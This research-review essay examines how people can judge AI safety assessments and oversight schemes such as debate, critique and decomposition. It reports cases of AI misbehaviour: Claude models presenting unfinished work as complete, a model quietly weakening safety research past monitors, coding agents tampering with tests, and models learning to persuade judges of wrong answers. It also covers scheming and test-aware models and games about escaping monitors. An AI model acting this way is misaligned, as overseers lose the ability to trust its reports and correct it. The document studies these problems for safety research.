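Economists study credence goods as a case of the principal–agent problem, in which a principal hires an agent whose interests differ from the principal's and whose work is hard to monitor. The agent's gain from this is called an agency rent. The AI researcher Paul Christiano fears that AI systems could gradually gain influence until people lose control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that this fear does not fit the economic research, because agency rents are usually modest in the cases economists study.

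Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, conclude that principal-agent research neither contradicts Christiano's scenario nor provides much information about it. AI systems could earn ordinary rents and later use their accumulated influence against people. The models measure the size of the rents, not what the agent does with them. For example, if an employee buys a gun with their wages and shoots their employer, the harm is enormous, but it isn't an agency rent.

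The models are also little help in understanding accidents in which an AI does something its designers never considered, because nearly all of them assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent. The boiler owner, for example, doesn't know which fault the boiler has but knows that only two repairs are possible. Carlier and Davidson also found only two models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They add that small changes in a model's assumptions can reverse its conclusions, so results about human employees may not apply to AI.

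Hanson replied that he had not called the research strong evidence against the scenario. He meant that people who think AI will be radically different from other agents should have to argue for it. That is fair, but the lack of models in which the principal is weaker than the agent is a reason to doubt that past cases are a good guide.

Stuart Armstrong objects in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that Hanson's argument depends on institutions or rivals being able to stop AI systems from abusing their position. Carlier and Davidson agree that such enforcement might fail with very powerful systems, but they expect people to stop using AIs that they can't hold to a contract. Evidence from credence goods makes that expectation less reassuring, because clients won't know to stop using a dishonest specialist if they never notice the dishonesty.

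Carlier and Davidson consider it more promising to build new models of the size of AI agents' rents. Rents tend to rise as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor, and to fall with competition. Competition among AI systems could be intense because they are easy to copy. In the laboratory experiment, though, competition lowered prices without making the market more efficient, unless sellers were liable. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose drawing on related research on contracts that can't specify everything the principal wants.

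Researchers have also begun to use language models in credence-goods experiments. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) combines simulations with experiments on people. In one of its markets, people play in groups of four experts and four consumers, first without any protection and then with verifiability and liability in random order. Each expert decides how to treat every consumer before learning which consumers chose that expert. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studies markets in which the participants are language-model agents.

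In the standard version of this game, the expert always learns the true fault, so a wrong treatment can't be blamed on misdiagnosis. This makes the game a cleaner test of honesty than a visit to a dentist. But the consumer also knows every treatment the expert could choose, so the game can't test how well liability or verifiability would restrain an AI that finds an option its client never considered.

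## Assessing whether a new AI model is safe

An AI company deciding whether to release a new model needs an expert opinion that it can't fully check. Increasingly, the experts may be the company's own AI systems. They have to judge whether the model is aligned, meaning that it reliably tries to do what its developers and users intend. This partly means predicting rare behaviour from indirect signs, and the judgement can be wrong because everyone overlooked the same danger. The model may also behave better when it can tell it is being tested.

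### What the assessment must establish

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, call the final verdict on a new model an overall safety assessment. It is an estimate of the probability that the model is not scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden goal. The assessment could be a long risk report or one person's opinion. It should be calibrated, meaning that if assessors give each of 1,000 models a 1% chance of scheming, about ten should be schemers, although no company will have that many models to check this with.

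Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents does more of the research needed to make the next generation safe. Agent 0 helps show that Agent 1 isn't scheming, Agent 1 helps show the same for Agent 2, and so on. The hope is that each model will be only slightly more capable than the last, so that the older one can still do the research. They assume that Agent 0 isn't scheming, because they want to know whether the plan could fail without sabotage. They think it could, because even sincere research might produce a confident but wrong assessment. A company would then release a scheming model and use it to help assess its successor.

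Researchers can't safely give a model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. They measure proxies, such as whether it answers honestly in tests, or whether tools that read its internal activity show signs of deception. Someone must then judge what these results imply about how the model will behave in real use. Doctors who judged heart drugs by their effect on irregular heartbeats had the same problem, but they could eventually run a trial that counted deaths. Running more ordinary tests doesn't remove the need for judgement, since even a long run without failures is weak evidence that very rare failures won't happen.

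Bowkis and colleagues class assessing a new model's safety as a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning one on which human judgement is systematically wrong. They compare it with the 19th-century belief that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether. Physicists widely accepted this until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to abandon it. Scientists usually correct such mistakes through further attempts, but a company that wrongly declares a model safe may discover its error only when the model causes a catastrophe.

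Their paper makes an argument and reports no experiment. It describes how an assessment could go wrong but does not estimate how likely that is.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an assessment of this kind. One of its main claims is that Anthropic's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Four supporting claims are based on experience with earlier models, experience with "adversarially-designed training processes", the way Anthropic trained the new models, and tests of their alignment. Each supporting claim is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

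Several pieces of evidence can together justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them could, but only if they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could be such a reason. If so, the new models may have passed the alignment tests by behaving well when watched, and this may also explain the good experience with earlier models.

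Anthropic also claims that its analysis of possible threats is sufficient. This is hard to confirm, like any claim that nothing is missing. The report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, so AI systems already help to judge these assessments.

### Ten reassuring studies

Suppose ten studies examine a new model. Each comes out reassuring with probability 0.8 if the model is safe and 0.4 if it isn't, so one reassuring result doubles the odds that the model is safe. If the studies are independent, ten reassuring results multiply the odds by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. A judge who started with even odds would then put the probability that the model is unsafe at about 0.1%.

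Now suppose that all ten studies rely on one assumption, such as a particular theory of why AI models behave as they do. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is false. In that case, each study comes out reassuring with probability 0.8 whether or not the model is safe. The chance of ten reassuring results is then

0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.107 if the model is safe, and

0.9 × 0.4<sup>10</sup> + 0.1 × 0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.0108 if it isn't.

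The results now favour safety by only about 10 to 1, and the risk is about 9%, more than 90 times the first estimate. If a false assumption guaranteed that every study would give a reassuring result, the ratio would be about 2 to 1 and the risk about 34%.

Almost all of the 9% comes from the chance that the assumption is false, so more studies of the same kind would barely help. Even 1,000 reassuring results would leave the risk at 9.1%. Research that cut the chance of a false assumption from 10% to 5% would lower the risk to about 4.8%.

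A reviewer who checked the studies one at a time would probably miss the problem, because allowing for the doubtful assumption in a single study lowers the ratio only from 2 to about 1.82. A careful reviewer could make that correction ten times, multiply the results, and conclude that the evidence favours safety by 395 to 1, with a risk of 0.25%. Each study's figure would be right, but the true risk would be about 36 times as high. Bowkis and colleagues warn that an assessment can be catastrophically flawed in this way even if no piece of evidence is wrong.

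When safety studies share a false assumption, researchers can't detect it from the results, because an unsafe model studied under that assumption produces the same pattern of results as a safe one. Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique. Others are harder, and a group of papers can be dependent as a whole even when no two of them depend on each other. A dependency can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

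Using fewer studies would simplify the dependencies, but the judge would have to trust whoever selected them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. A second AI would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and the first would score well if the predictions matched. People would have less to check, but the first AI would be rewarded for reproducing the original conclusions, including any that depend on a false assumption.

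### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

Human researchers make correlated mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in AI-made research may be harder to find:

- **Training for approval.** People reward research that looks right to them, so the errors that survive are the ones they tend not to notice.
- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so tell the model under study that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it.
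- **Shared origins.** Copies of one model have the same weights and training, and probably share more blind spots than separate human research groups.
- **Volume.** Agents can produce far more studies, which leaves reviewers less time for each and allows more hidden dependencies.
- **Arguments people can't follow.** Future safety research may rely on concepts that no human reviewer understands.

The first reason has some support from experience. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that when he used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for large tasks that were hard to check, the models often skipped the trickier parts and presented the work as finished. When he asked whether they had completed all the instructions, they typically said at once that they hadn't. He doesn't think they were deliberately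 sabotaging the work. He suspects that training had rewarded them for appearing to succeed.

Having another AI review the work helped only partly. After reading a write-up, reviewers sometimes believed that a model had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when told to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs in which the model cheated accomplished less but looked better, so the reviewers' verdicts could be poorly correlated with actual progress. A company that kept only the best-reviewed runs might therefore select for cheating.

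This is Greenblatt's experience alone, with models that have since been replaced and often on tasks near the limit of their abilities. He gave a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But he thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work may not be much easier than doing it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its newer models had done weaker work on some safety research without saying so, and that its monitors had mostly missed this.

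### Judging the work or its author

A reader who can't check a textbook on string theory may still trust it because of who wrote it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes judging an output, such as the textbook, from judging the process that produced it. Most real evaluations combine the two. When people review a colleague's research, they often have good reason to believe the colleague was trying to get the right answer. They may have less reason to believe this about an AI, so they have to examine its output more closely.

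Researchers can judge the process in two main ways. They can observe how an AI behaves on tasks they can check, and work out whether it will behave the same way on tasks they can't. They can also look inside the model for signs of how it reaches its answers. The first method is like sending a dentist a test patient whose teeth need no treatment. The test works only if the dentist doesn't recognise the patient, and a scheming model would have strong reason to do good work where people can check it. Carlsmith therefore considers detecting and preventing scheming an especially important part of judging the process.

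Judging the process also makes the plan for successive generations partly circular. If people trust the assessment of Agent 2 because Agent 1 wrote it, they are relying on the earlier assessment of Agent 1. Bowkis and colleagues see a similar problem in training an AI on an easier task and hoping the skill carries over. For example, an AI could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, but if those tests measure honesty poorly, the training may not help it design better ones.

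Carlsmith also divides research by how people evaluate it. In some research, the goal is to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. Normal science takes more interpretation to evaluate, but experiments can test its predictions, and people have a fairly good record of judging it. Conceptual research, such as philosophy, can't be tested this way before people must decide whether to accept it, so they can only think and argue, and they often keep disagreeing.

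He classes much alignment research as normal science, which gives him hope that people can safely automate it. But he considers a safety assessment partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. A company could therefore automate nearly all its safety experiments and still have to make the final judgement by conceptual reasoning, which is the kind of evaluation people do worst.

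Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of overcoming this. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on how to supervise and understand AI systems, and people could then apply the best methods to conceptual questions. He also expects companies to work hard on evaluation problems that hold back profitable uses of AI. He disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues largely about whether methods that work on checkable questions will still work on the final judgement. They propose testing this on completed research projects whose results an AI hasn't seen, where the answer is at least known.

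### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The answer matters for safety because Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for the automation of AI research, though the investigation did not assess whether any model was safe. The question should be easier to answer than whether a model is aligned, since much of the evidence is benchmark scores.

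METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations. Both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it. METR's team had spent eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, so lack of access can't fully explain the uncertainty.

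Published estimates of how fast models are improving illustrate the problem. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main index of benchmark scores gave a ratio of 1.9, but other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations METR offered for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, which would mean the speed-up is smaller than it seems. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

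Outsiders can't settle this by checking METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers advance faster. Readers therefore have to judge the process more than the output, by considering METR's independence and record.

People who broadly agree about the evidence can still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. After reading the findings, Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, went further and wrote that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have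 been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

Reviewers can sometimes reject an argument without knowing whether its conclusion is true. In May 2026, METR found that the corresponding part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and questions that were not detailed enough. Finding such flaws takes much less work than measuring the risk, but a report that passes this kind of review may still leave out important evidence.

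How much the reviewer can see therefore matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. A reviewer who sees only the company's report can test whether the stated evidence supports the conclusion, but can't search the company's records for evidence that contradicts it.

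### Different kinds of evidence

Leike is more hopeful, arguing in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He would be sceptical if automated audits were the only evidence, but he also points to fixed tests, tools for examining a model's internals, investigations by researchers, and daily use by millions of people. He reports that researchers who tried to make models misaligned on purpose had to push hard to succeed, and could then train the misalignment away.

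The ten-study example shows how much this variety could be worth. Suppose the studies rely on several assumptions instead of one, with the studies divided equally among them. Each assumption has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others:

| Separate assumptions | Odds in favour of safety | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 9.2% |
| 2 | 61 to 1 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 276 to 1 | 0.36% |
| 10 | 395 to 1 | 0.25% |

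Dividing the same ten studies between just two kinds of evidence removes most of the risk, but only if the kinds can fail separately. If there is also a 2% chance that something undermines all the kinds at once, the risk with five kinds rises from 0.36% to about 2.3%.

Leike's kinds of evidence are probably only partly independent. A model that recognises tests could behave deceptively in both the fixed tests and the researchers' investigations. Examining its internals might reveal the deception, because this method relies less on the model's behaviour. Ordinary users' experience is useful because they aren't testing the model, but few of their conversations give it a chance to do serious harm. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Leike cautioning that a problem can be solvable without having been solved.

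AI systems can already do some alignment research well when the results are measurable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8, each of which worked on one of ten problems, such as deception or flattering users. Each automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, and used benchmark scores to look for improvements. For all ten problems, the best methods significantly reduced the measured failures while largely preserving the model's other abilities. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also gave 28 experienced people up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the best automated methods did better than theirs.

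Selecting the methods with the best scores tends to exaggerate how good they are. But the improvements also appeared on a benchmark that the automated researchers hadn't used, in longer conversations run by an automated auditor, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. These checks make it much less likely that the methods only exploited quirks of the original benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because researchers can use a benchmark, rather than a fallible person's judgment, to determine whether a method works. They cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning as a reason to consider this kind of research comparatively safe to automate. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging", even though researchers can count common failures. Someone still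 has to judge whether a model with fewer measured failures is safe enough to release.

This success could even make that judgement harder. Once a company has used a benchmark to improve a model, a good score on it is weaker evidence that the model is safe, because training may have raised the score without fixing the underlying problem. The company then needs tests it did not use in training. People may have to design these for now, since Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful.

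## Which oversight schemes still work for each kind of work

A safety assessment is hard to judge for several reasons, and an oversight scheme that removes one may leave the others. The cases are therefore easier to compare when sorted by what makes them hard to judge.

### What defeats the judge

| What defeats the judge | Where it matters most | What more labour can do |
|---|---|---|
| The result comes too late | Research directions, long-range forecasts, long plans | Improve predictions somewhat, but not bring the result forward |
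| No safe or affordable test exists | Designs with rare failures, safety of a new AI model | Run more simulations, which may all omit the same danger |
| No independent standard exists | Trade-offs between values | Correct the facts, but not choose the weights |
| An omission gives the judge nothing to look at | Document searches, open-ended reports | Sample the discarded documents, but not ideas nobody had |
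| Someone hides a reply or a motive | Strategies, repairs, medical treatment | Search for damaging replies, or get second opinions |
| Judges share an error | Safety assessments, ratings of research ideas, forecasts of AI progress | Little, unless the new judges make different errors |

Some work is hard to judge only because judging it takes a lot of labour, and cheaper labour can solve that problem. Work is of this kind if a judge with unlimited competent labour, but no knowledge of how things will turn out, would reach a reliable verdict. That is true of the shortest tour, the attempts to replicate research papers, a sample of discarded documents, a limit-poker strategy, a broken computer and a small machine-learning experiment.

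Adding reviewers would only partly help with judging grant proposals, because it would remove only the random disagreement between them. No number of reviewers could settle how to weigh lives against years of life, or show today which 25-year forecast is right.

Cheap AI labour is also less useful than unlimited independent labour, because copies of a model repeat its mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured this on LLMBar, a test of AI judges. Within juries made up of a single Qwen3 model, the jurors' errors had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. If n jurors' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their verdicts is roughly as good as averaging

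n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. A Qwen3 jury of any size is therefore worth at most about 1.06 independent jurors. For juries of MiniMax models, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.71, the limit is about 1.5. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent either.

### The schemes compared

In the table below, "usable gap" means a judge using the scheme could usually tell the better of two competent pieces of work. "Partial" means the scheme can expose some faults or settle part of the question. "None" means the scheme adds little or its verdict comes too late. Researchers have tested few of these combinations, so most ratings are inferences from the case evidence.

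| Kind of work | Preference feedback | Outcome reward | Critique assistance | Debate | Decomposition | Consistency checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals and directions | partial | none | partial | none | partial | none |
| Single machine-learning experiments | none | usable gap | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Short-range forecasts | none | usable gap | partial | partial | partial | partial |
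| Long-range forecasts | none | none | partial | none | partial | partial |
| Long plans | none | partial | partial | none | partial | none |
| Trade-offs between values | none | none | partial | none | partial | partial |
| Designs with rare, serious failures | none | none | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Completeness of a document search | none | none | partial | partial | usable gap | partial |
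| Completeness of an open-ended report | none | none | partial | partial | partial | none |
| Strategies against an opponent | none | partial | usable gap | usable gap | partial | none |
| Repairs and medical treatment | none | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Safety of a new AI model | none | none | partial | none | partial | none |

Only five of the 72 cells show a usable gap, partly because the report covers only cases where judging seemed hard.

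Preference feedback works worst because it assumes that people can recognise better work without help. That assumption holds only in part, and only for grant panels, which can reject weak proposals. Judges may also be satisfied with bad work, like the lawyers with their searches or a patient with a needless filling. Training an AI on such verdicts would teach it to satisfy judges rather than to do good work.

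### When results can replace judgement

Outcome reward needs a result that arrives in time and measures what people care about. Single experiments and short-range forecasts meet both conditions. Whether long plans do is contested. Early results usually predicted the direction of the long-term effect on online platforms but predicted the wrong direction for the heart drugs, and a judge who has only the early results can't tell which case applies. For repairs, the outcome shows whether the boiler works but not whether it needed the repair. For strategies, the outcome reflects only the replies that opponents have already tried.

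Even a result that arrives quickly can stop measuring the right thing once an AI trains on it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen models, examined rewards for AI agents that write software. The usual reward depends on whether the finished code passes a set of tests. Some agents passed by looking up the published solution or tampering with the tests. Attempts that retrieved the solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts.

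The team filtered out tasks whose tests didn't match the instructions, and monitored how agents reached their answers. On three versions of a standard benchmark, the share of tasks that agents passed by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share they solved without cheating rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. Outcome rewards may therefore need regular repair to remain useful. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as the model improves, and that verifying a coding solution is now harder than generating one.

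The team also tried rewards based on less mechanical judgements. For websites, an AI judge clicked through the finished page in a browser, which made it harder to fool with long code than a judge that only read the code. For long software projects, where no set of tests covers everything the user wants, an AI evaluator compared the code with the specification. Training on the examples it selected worked better than training on randomly selected ones, so its verdicts contain some information. The team still considers a faithful verifier for such projects an open problem.

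### Confirming a flaw that someone else found

Critique assistance depends on flaws being easier to confirm than to find, which is true of most of the work in the table. The ratings are mostly "partial" because the critic still has to find the flaw, and finding none is only weak evidence that the work is sound. Strategy gets a higher rating because the judge can test a damaging reply by playing it out in a game or simulation, though usually not in a negotiation or a conflict.

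Even where judging seems easier than doing, the benefit of AI help to human judges can be hard to detect. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described an OpenAI experiment in which people judged whether code was correct without being allowed to run it. They did better on average with an AI critic, but the difference could have been due to chance, and he called the verdict "a resounding 'maybe'". He also said that evaluation is easier than generation "in particular for alignment research", but didn't present a measurement of that.

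A judge can also reject flawed work without knowing what is wrong with it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long answers in fields such as medicine, science, law and programming, with experts' notes on the errors. On a set of difficult medical questions, the best AI model separated sound answers from flawed ones with an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.55 for a clinician. The model identified the actual error in 80% of the flawed answers, and the clinician in 34%.

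In the hardest test, the arguments reached the right verdict on a computer program for the wrong reasons. The best model explained the fault in only 40% of the arguments, and human experts did so in 26%. These scores may be low partly because it was unclear what counted as the error, since the experts often disagreed. But a reviewer who already agrees with a safety report's conclusion has a similar task, and these results suggest that neither people nor AI critics are good at it.

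In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model answered programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. Adding the critic raised the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what it said. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before relying on a critic, though they treat the rule as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. The test requires problems with known answers, so nobody could run it directly on trade-offs between values.

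Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts. A single critique may therefore be nearly as good as a full debate for judging finished work.

### Debates that reach a point the judge can settle

In theory, debate can greatly reduce the judge's work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which one AI writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with s steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million steps.

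Debate works for computations because a wrong computation contains at least one wrong step, which the judge can check in isolation. Many of the disputes in the table have no such step. Two AIs debating a research direction can settle whether a proposed experiment is feasible, but they still have to argue about how much the direction will eventually produce. Debate therefore rates below critique assistance in five rows. A critic can report a flaw and leave the decision open, but a debate has to end with a winner, even when only a question of values is left.

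For years, experiments couldn't separate this use of debate from the simpler one of passing on information. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported early in 2024 that debate helped judges answer questions about a text they couldn't see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks. When the debaters could quote from an article hidden from the judge, debate beat having the judge answer alone, but it was no better than showing the judge the article. On mathematics, science and logic questions, where nothing was hidden, debate had a small advantage or none.

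Debate did consistently better than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer. When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, but they noticed wrong answers more often in debate. Preventing an AI from misleading the judge is useful, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate than when judging alone.

### As the overseen system gets stronger

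In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI being overseen grows. AI models played four games in which one side tries to defeat the other's oversight. In Mafia, villagers look for a killer among them. The other three games have a judge listening to a debate, a reviewer looking for a backdoor in code, and a monitor trying to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis.

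They measured ability in Elo points, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. They then considered a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next. Every link must hold, so three steps with an 80% chance each would succeed only 51% of the time. With the best number of steps, the estimated chance of overseeing a model 400 points stronger was:

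| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an escape | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate is only 1.7 percentage points better than guessing. It is far higher than those for the other games, but the rates aren't directly comparable because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games.

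More encouragingly, more capable judges did better on the main set of debate questions, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. In the backdoor game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the reviewer. That game is closer than debate to strategy against a hidden opponent, so a scheme's success in debate may be weak evidence that it would work for that kind of task. All four games are simplified, and the models were told to deceive, so they may have behaved differently from a model with its own hidden goal.

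### Recent tests of debate

Debate may help human judges more than AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve after a conversation with a single AI adviser. Guessing would give 50%, so most of the gain came from correcting mistaken first impressions, and people still often chose the false statement after a debate.

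Groups did best when people voted separately and the researchers weighted the votes, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. When copies of one model deliberated, a minority with the right answer yielded to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one. An AI company that replaced human judges with cheaper models could therefore lose the benefit that made debate attractive.

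Training is a harder test, because the AI learns whatever persuades the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using only a weaker model's verdicts. Without a critic to argue against its solutions, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the model was trained on the right answers.

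The more important difference was that accuracy stayed near its peak. If nobody can measure accuracy, nobody knows when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy falls after its peak is dangerous. But the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. That limit may suit critiques of a faulty step in a calculation better than critiques of a doubtful assumption behind ten safety studies.

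Cooperation may suit weak judges better than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. Judges did better with this method than with debate in 10 of 12 conditions. The weakest judges benefited most consistently, while debate was effective with stronger ones. On one set of very hard questions, a pair of advisers helped most when the judge saw only their separate answers.

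### Splitting a judgement and putting it back together

Decomposition works only when the parts are easier to judge than the whole and there is a sound way to combine the judgments. A document search meets both conditions, because a judge can assess a sample of documents one at a time and extrapolate to the full set. A grant proposal meets only the first, because reviewers weigh the same weaknesses differently. When a question involves values, judges can separate out the factual parts but must still decide how much weight to give each value.

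For safety assessments, Bowkis and colleagues doubt both conditions. One part of an assessment might be deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a new model, and experts may disagree about that too. Bowkis and colleagues argue that splitting the assessment is still worthwhile if each part is easier than the whole, but that no existing method is good at combining uncertain answers that may be wrong for the same reason.

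A dishonest AI can also choose the parts of its argument so that nobody can find the false one. Suppose it claims that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. The AI divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no actual factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know one of these claims is false, but neither can feasibly work out which.

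*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy. One AI, the prover, splits the question into claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then earns a reward by picking a wrong probability and saying whether it is too high or too low. Suppose each claim says that one of 1,000 ranges contains no factor, and nobody knows which range does contain one. The estimator can give each claim a 99.9% chance of being true. The prover can't find a large error in those numbers, so it earns very little.

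An honest prover can reliably win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a chance

ρ × ε

of being wrong, however the errors in the parts are related. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, and ρ is 4. But if a conclusion requires all of 100 parts to be right, ρ is 100. Each part could fail in a different 1% of cases, and the conclusion would then always be wrong.

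Much of the work in the table resembles the 100 parts more than the drug studies, because one dangerous condition makes a design unsafe, one missing fact can ruin a report, and one reply can defeat a strategy. The prover can split such a claim in stages to make each stage more stable, but the guaranteed average reward for honesty shrinks with each stage. After d stages it is 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, or 1/256 for ρ = 4 and three stages. If no stable argument exists, the method rejects correct conclusions along with false ones, which is safe but not useful.

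An earlier version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version fixes this. The theorem assumes that people answer the smallest questions correctly, and its protection against a dishonest prover holds on average over many questions. A company deciding whether to release a model has only one question, and some parts of it are the kind experts disagree on.

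### Contradictions and their limits

Consistency checks detect bad work only when its answers contradict each other, which is likely when the cause of an error varies from one answer to the next. The tests of repair shops and dentists used the same idea, changing the customer's insurance or clothes while keeping the problem the same.

The checks fail when the same error runs through all the work, such as a false assumption behind ten safety studies. Long plans and research directions are rated "none" for a similar reason. A plan can be free of contradictions and still rest on a wrong belief about the world.

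### How few tests used this kind of work

The comparisons described here used mainly mathematics, logic, programming, reading comprehension and scientific facts, where researchers know the answers and can score the judge. None tested the schemes on grant proposals, real forecasts, plans lasting years, trade-offs between values or new physical designs. The closest to these were the games with backdoors and escapes, which involve a hidden opponent, and the long software projects, which have no complete test.

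Elasky and colleagues want to use debate for research ideas, experimental design and long-range planning. Kenton and Janzer's team lists open-ended research and value trade-offs among the tasks that most need it. Neither group tested these kinds of work, so applying their results to them is a guess.

Researchers could test more of the table without knowing which work is best. Leike recommends adding a flaw to a piece of work and checking whether a scheme helps the judge prefer the original. A funder could do this with proposals, or an engineering firm with designs. He notes that the result depends heavily on which flaws people add and how natural they look. A scheme that catches a planted arithmetic error in a reactor design may still miss a false belief shared by the designers, reviewers and people planting the errors.
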